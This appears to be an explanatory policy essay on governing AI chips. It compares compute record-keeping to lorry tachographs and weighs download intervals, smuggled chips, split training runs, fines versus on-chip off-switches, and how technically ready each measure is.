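Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, warn that governments could use hardware monitoring to spy on people who use chips for legitimate purposes. A usage rule could reduce this risk by covering only data-centre chips. The Huizenga text has a similar limit, requiring no security measures for chips that are neither designed nor marketed for AI data centres.

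### Why wait 90 days?

The download interval made sense for lorries because someone originally had to go to the vehicle with a reader, whereas accelerators in a data centre normally have a fast network connection. If 100,000 chips each sent a 64-byte record every minute, they would need less than one megabit per second in total, which an ordinary home internet connection can handle.

NVIDIA is already moving towards regular reporting of where its chips are. On 30 November 2026, it announced that its neocloud customers outside the United States, which rent out AI computing power, would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. According to Faisal, the software can track chips for US government audits.

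Continuous reporting would make the 90-day deadline unimportant for most commercial data centres. But some sites, such as military ones, may have no outside connection, and even good connections fail. A government might also refuse to send a live record of its computing to another country. Live data would be especially sensitive because they would show a training run in progress, whereas a three-month-old file might describe one that had already finished.

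A sensible rule would therefore combine the two. Connected chips would report every day or every minute, and chips that couldn't would store their records until the next download. At an offline site, an inspector could collect the files in person. The law would require a download at least every 90 days, as it does for companies that download their tachographs remotely every night.

### Chips and training runs that escape the records

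Better record-keeping in new chips does not affect chips already in use. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If 10,000 of them, about 2%, each ran at 400 trillion operations a second, they could complete a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days.

The EU eventually made companies in international transport replace their paper tachographs, but replacing a tachograph is much easier than adding a protected counter to a finished chip. A government could require a separate monitoring device for existing chips, or use cloud bills and site inspections until newer chips replaced them. None of these measures would work for smuggled chips that the government couldn't locate.

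A developer could also spread a training run across chips that different companies operate, and training runs have no equivalent of a driver card to link the parts. Ansari describes a calculation by RAND, a US research institute, in which a developer disguises the training of the language model BLOOM, about 5.8 × 10²³ operations, as 58 separate jobs of 10²² each. Startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections between continents, so the chips don't have to be in the same place.

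The job number in each record would be a rough substitute for a driver card. The developer would have to use the same number for the whole run, and regulators could add up the operations recorded under it at every data centre. A dishonest developer could use several numbers, just as some drivers use a friend's card. To catch this, regulators would have to compare the timing and network traffic of supposedly separate jobs, and operators in different countries would have to share their records.

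### Fine the operator or stop the chip?

A fine deters an operator from losing a record only if it is larger than what the operator would lose by showing it. Fines the size of those for tachograph offences would be far too small for AI chips. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, renting 10,000 chips for 90 days costs $43 million, about 4,000 times the highest Dutch tachograph fine of €10,375.

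A regulator could remove much of the incentive to lose the file of a run that broke the limit by assuming the worst about missing records. The running total shows how many operations took place, so the law could treat all of them as part of a single forbidden run unless the operator proved otherwise. The regulator could also withdraw the operator's permission to run large data centres, which might matter more than a fine.

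This would do little to restrain a government that was secretly training a model for itself. It could accept whatever penalty other countries imposed, especially if it thought the model would give it a military advantage. Ansari argues that protection against states should ensure that tampering leaves evidence, as nuclear inspections aim to do, but need not make it impossible. A gap in the chain would warn other countries, but with a download every 90 days, the warning might come only after the training run had finished.

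A chip that stopped working without a receipt could act sooner. Suppose the regulator's server checks each download and returns a signed receipt, and the chip stops if 120 days pass without a new one. The operator would have 30 days to fix a missed download, and the chip would stop 54 days before its memory was full, so it could never overwrite a record that the regulator hadn't received.

Petrie has designed an off-switch that could enforce this. As Ansari describes it, thousands of small security blocks across the chip each control a piece of essential circuitry. Each block has a usage allowance that runs down as the chip works, and a signed licence tops it up. When the allowance runs out, the block disables its part of the chip. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors, although Ansari doubts that such small blocks can fit protection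 against physical attacks. RAND describes a milder scheme in which a chip without a valid licence slows to 1% of its normal performance.

| | Fine the operator | Stop the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a missed download | The chip keeps working and the operator may pay later | The chip stops after 120 days |
| What the regulator needs | Legal power over the operator | New hardware and control of the receipts |
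| Effect of a mistake | A company appeals against a fine | An honest operator's chips may stop |
| How a hostile state could respond | Ignore the penalty | Attack the off-switch or use other chips |

Stopping chips by mistake could do a lot of damage. If 0.1% of receipts failed to arrive, 100 out of 100,000 chips would stop, and each could hold up a training run on thousands of others. The 30 extra days should be enough to fix most such problems. A stolen signing key would be worse, because the thief could issue false receipts. If the regulator then cancelled the key, honest operators' chips might stop until they received a new one.

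The political objections are even greater. Whoever issued the receipts could withhold them to shut down another country's data centres. According to Bernabei and colleagues, France's AI Commission complained that a 2023 US executive order on AI would strengthen American dominance, even though the order contained no such shutdown power. Several governments could share control of the receipts, but Ansari found no detailed design for this. US lawmakers are wary too, and the Huizenga text specifies that it doesn't direct the Commerce Department to require a "kill switch".

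For companies within a regulator's reach, large fines and the threat of losing a licence seem a better choice than an off-switch. An off-switch would help most in countries where no outside court can enforce a fine, but their governments have the most reason to reject it. It also wouldn't make the records more accurate, because a chip with a manipulated counter would still get its receipts.

### How ready is the technology?

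Ansari rates each way of governing AI hardware on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" means that a working system exists, "near-term" that engineers could build one without new research, "requires R&D" that the idea is plausible but lacks a working prototype, and "speculative" that there is no clear way to build it. The ratings for the parts of a download-and-keep rule are:

| Part | Rating |
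|---|---|
| Cloud providers' usage and billing records | Currently deployable |
| On-site inspections | Currently deployable |
| Register of chips | Near-term |
| Signed statements from a chip | Near-term with existing security features; requires R&D to resist a state that has the chip |
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Proof of how a developer trained a model | Requires R&D |
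| Off-switch in the chip | Requires R&D |
| Remote shutdown | Requires R&D; politically speculative |

The archive and the inspections could therefore start now, but the protected counter needed to supply the records doesn't exist yet. A regulator that began today would have to rely on data from the operator's own systems, much as if a lorry company kept its own logbook.

The ratings are one researcher's judgement, based on published work, and chipmakers may have made more progress in private. Ansari also chose the more cautious rating when sources disagreed. For cooperative companies, the rating for counting operations may be too pessimistic. The H100 already has counters for operations, network traffic and power, and a regulator could use them if it trusted the operator not to interfere. Ansari suggests using such counters for domestic regulation first and developing sealed hardware for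 international agreements. Tachographs developed similarly, with later generations adding stronger cryptography and satellite checks.

The rating for inspections may be too generous. An inspector can walk into a data centre and count chips, but Ansari also cites research that found that the most demanding audits, those designed to catch active deception, are not yet feasible. Rahman and Tajdari's tests on disguised training runs suggest that software could help inspectors decide where to look, but it failed on some disguises too often for its results to serve as proof.

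Ansari reports an estimate that protected counters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that chips with them would take another four years to come into wide use. If work began at the end of 2026, these chips would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Requiring the counters may be harder by then. Only a few companies can currently make the most advanced chips, which lets a few governments set conditions for nearly all of these chips, but Ansari thinks this advantage could disappear between about 2032 and 2036.

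Ansari recommends that governments pay for the research first rather than pass laws that assume the equipment already exists. With digital tachographs, the EU legislated first, and new lorries didn't have to carry them until eight years later.
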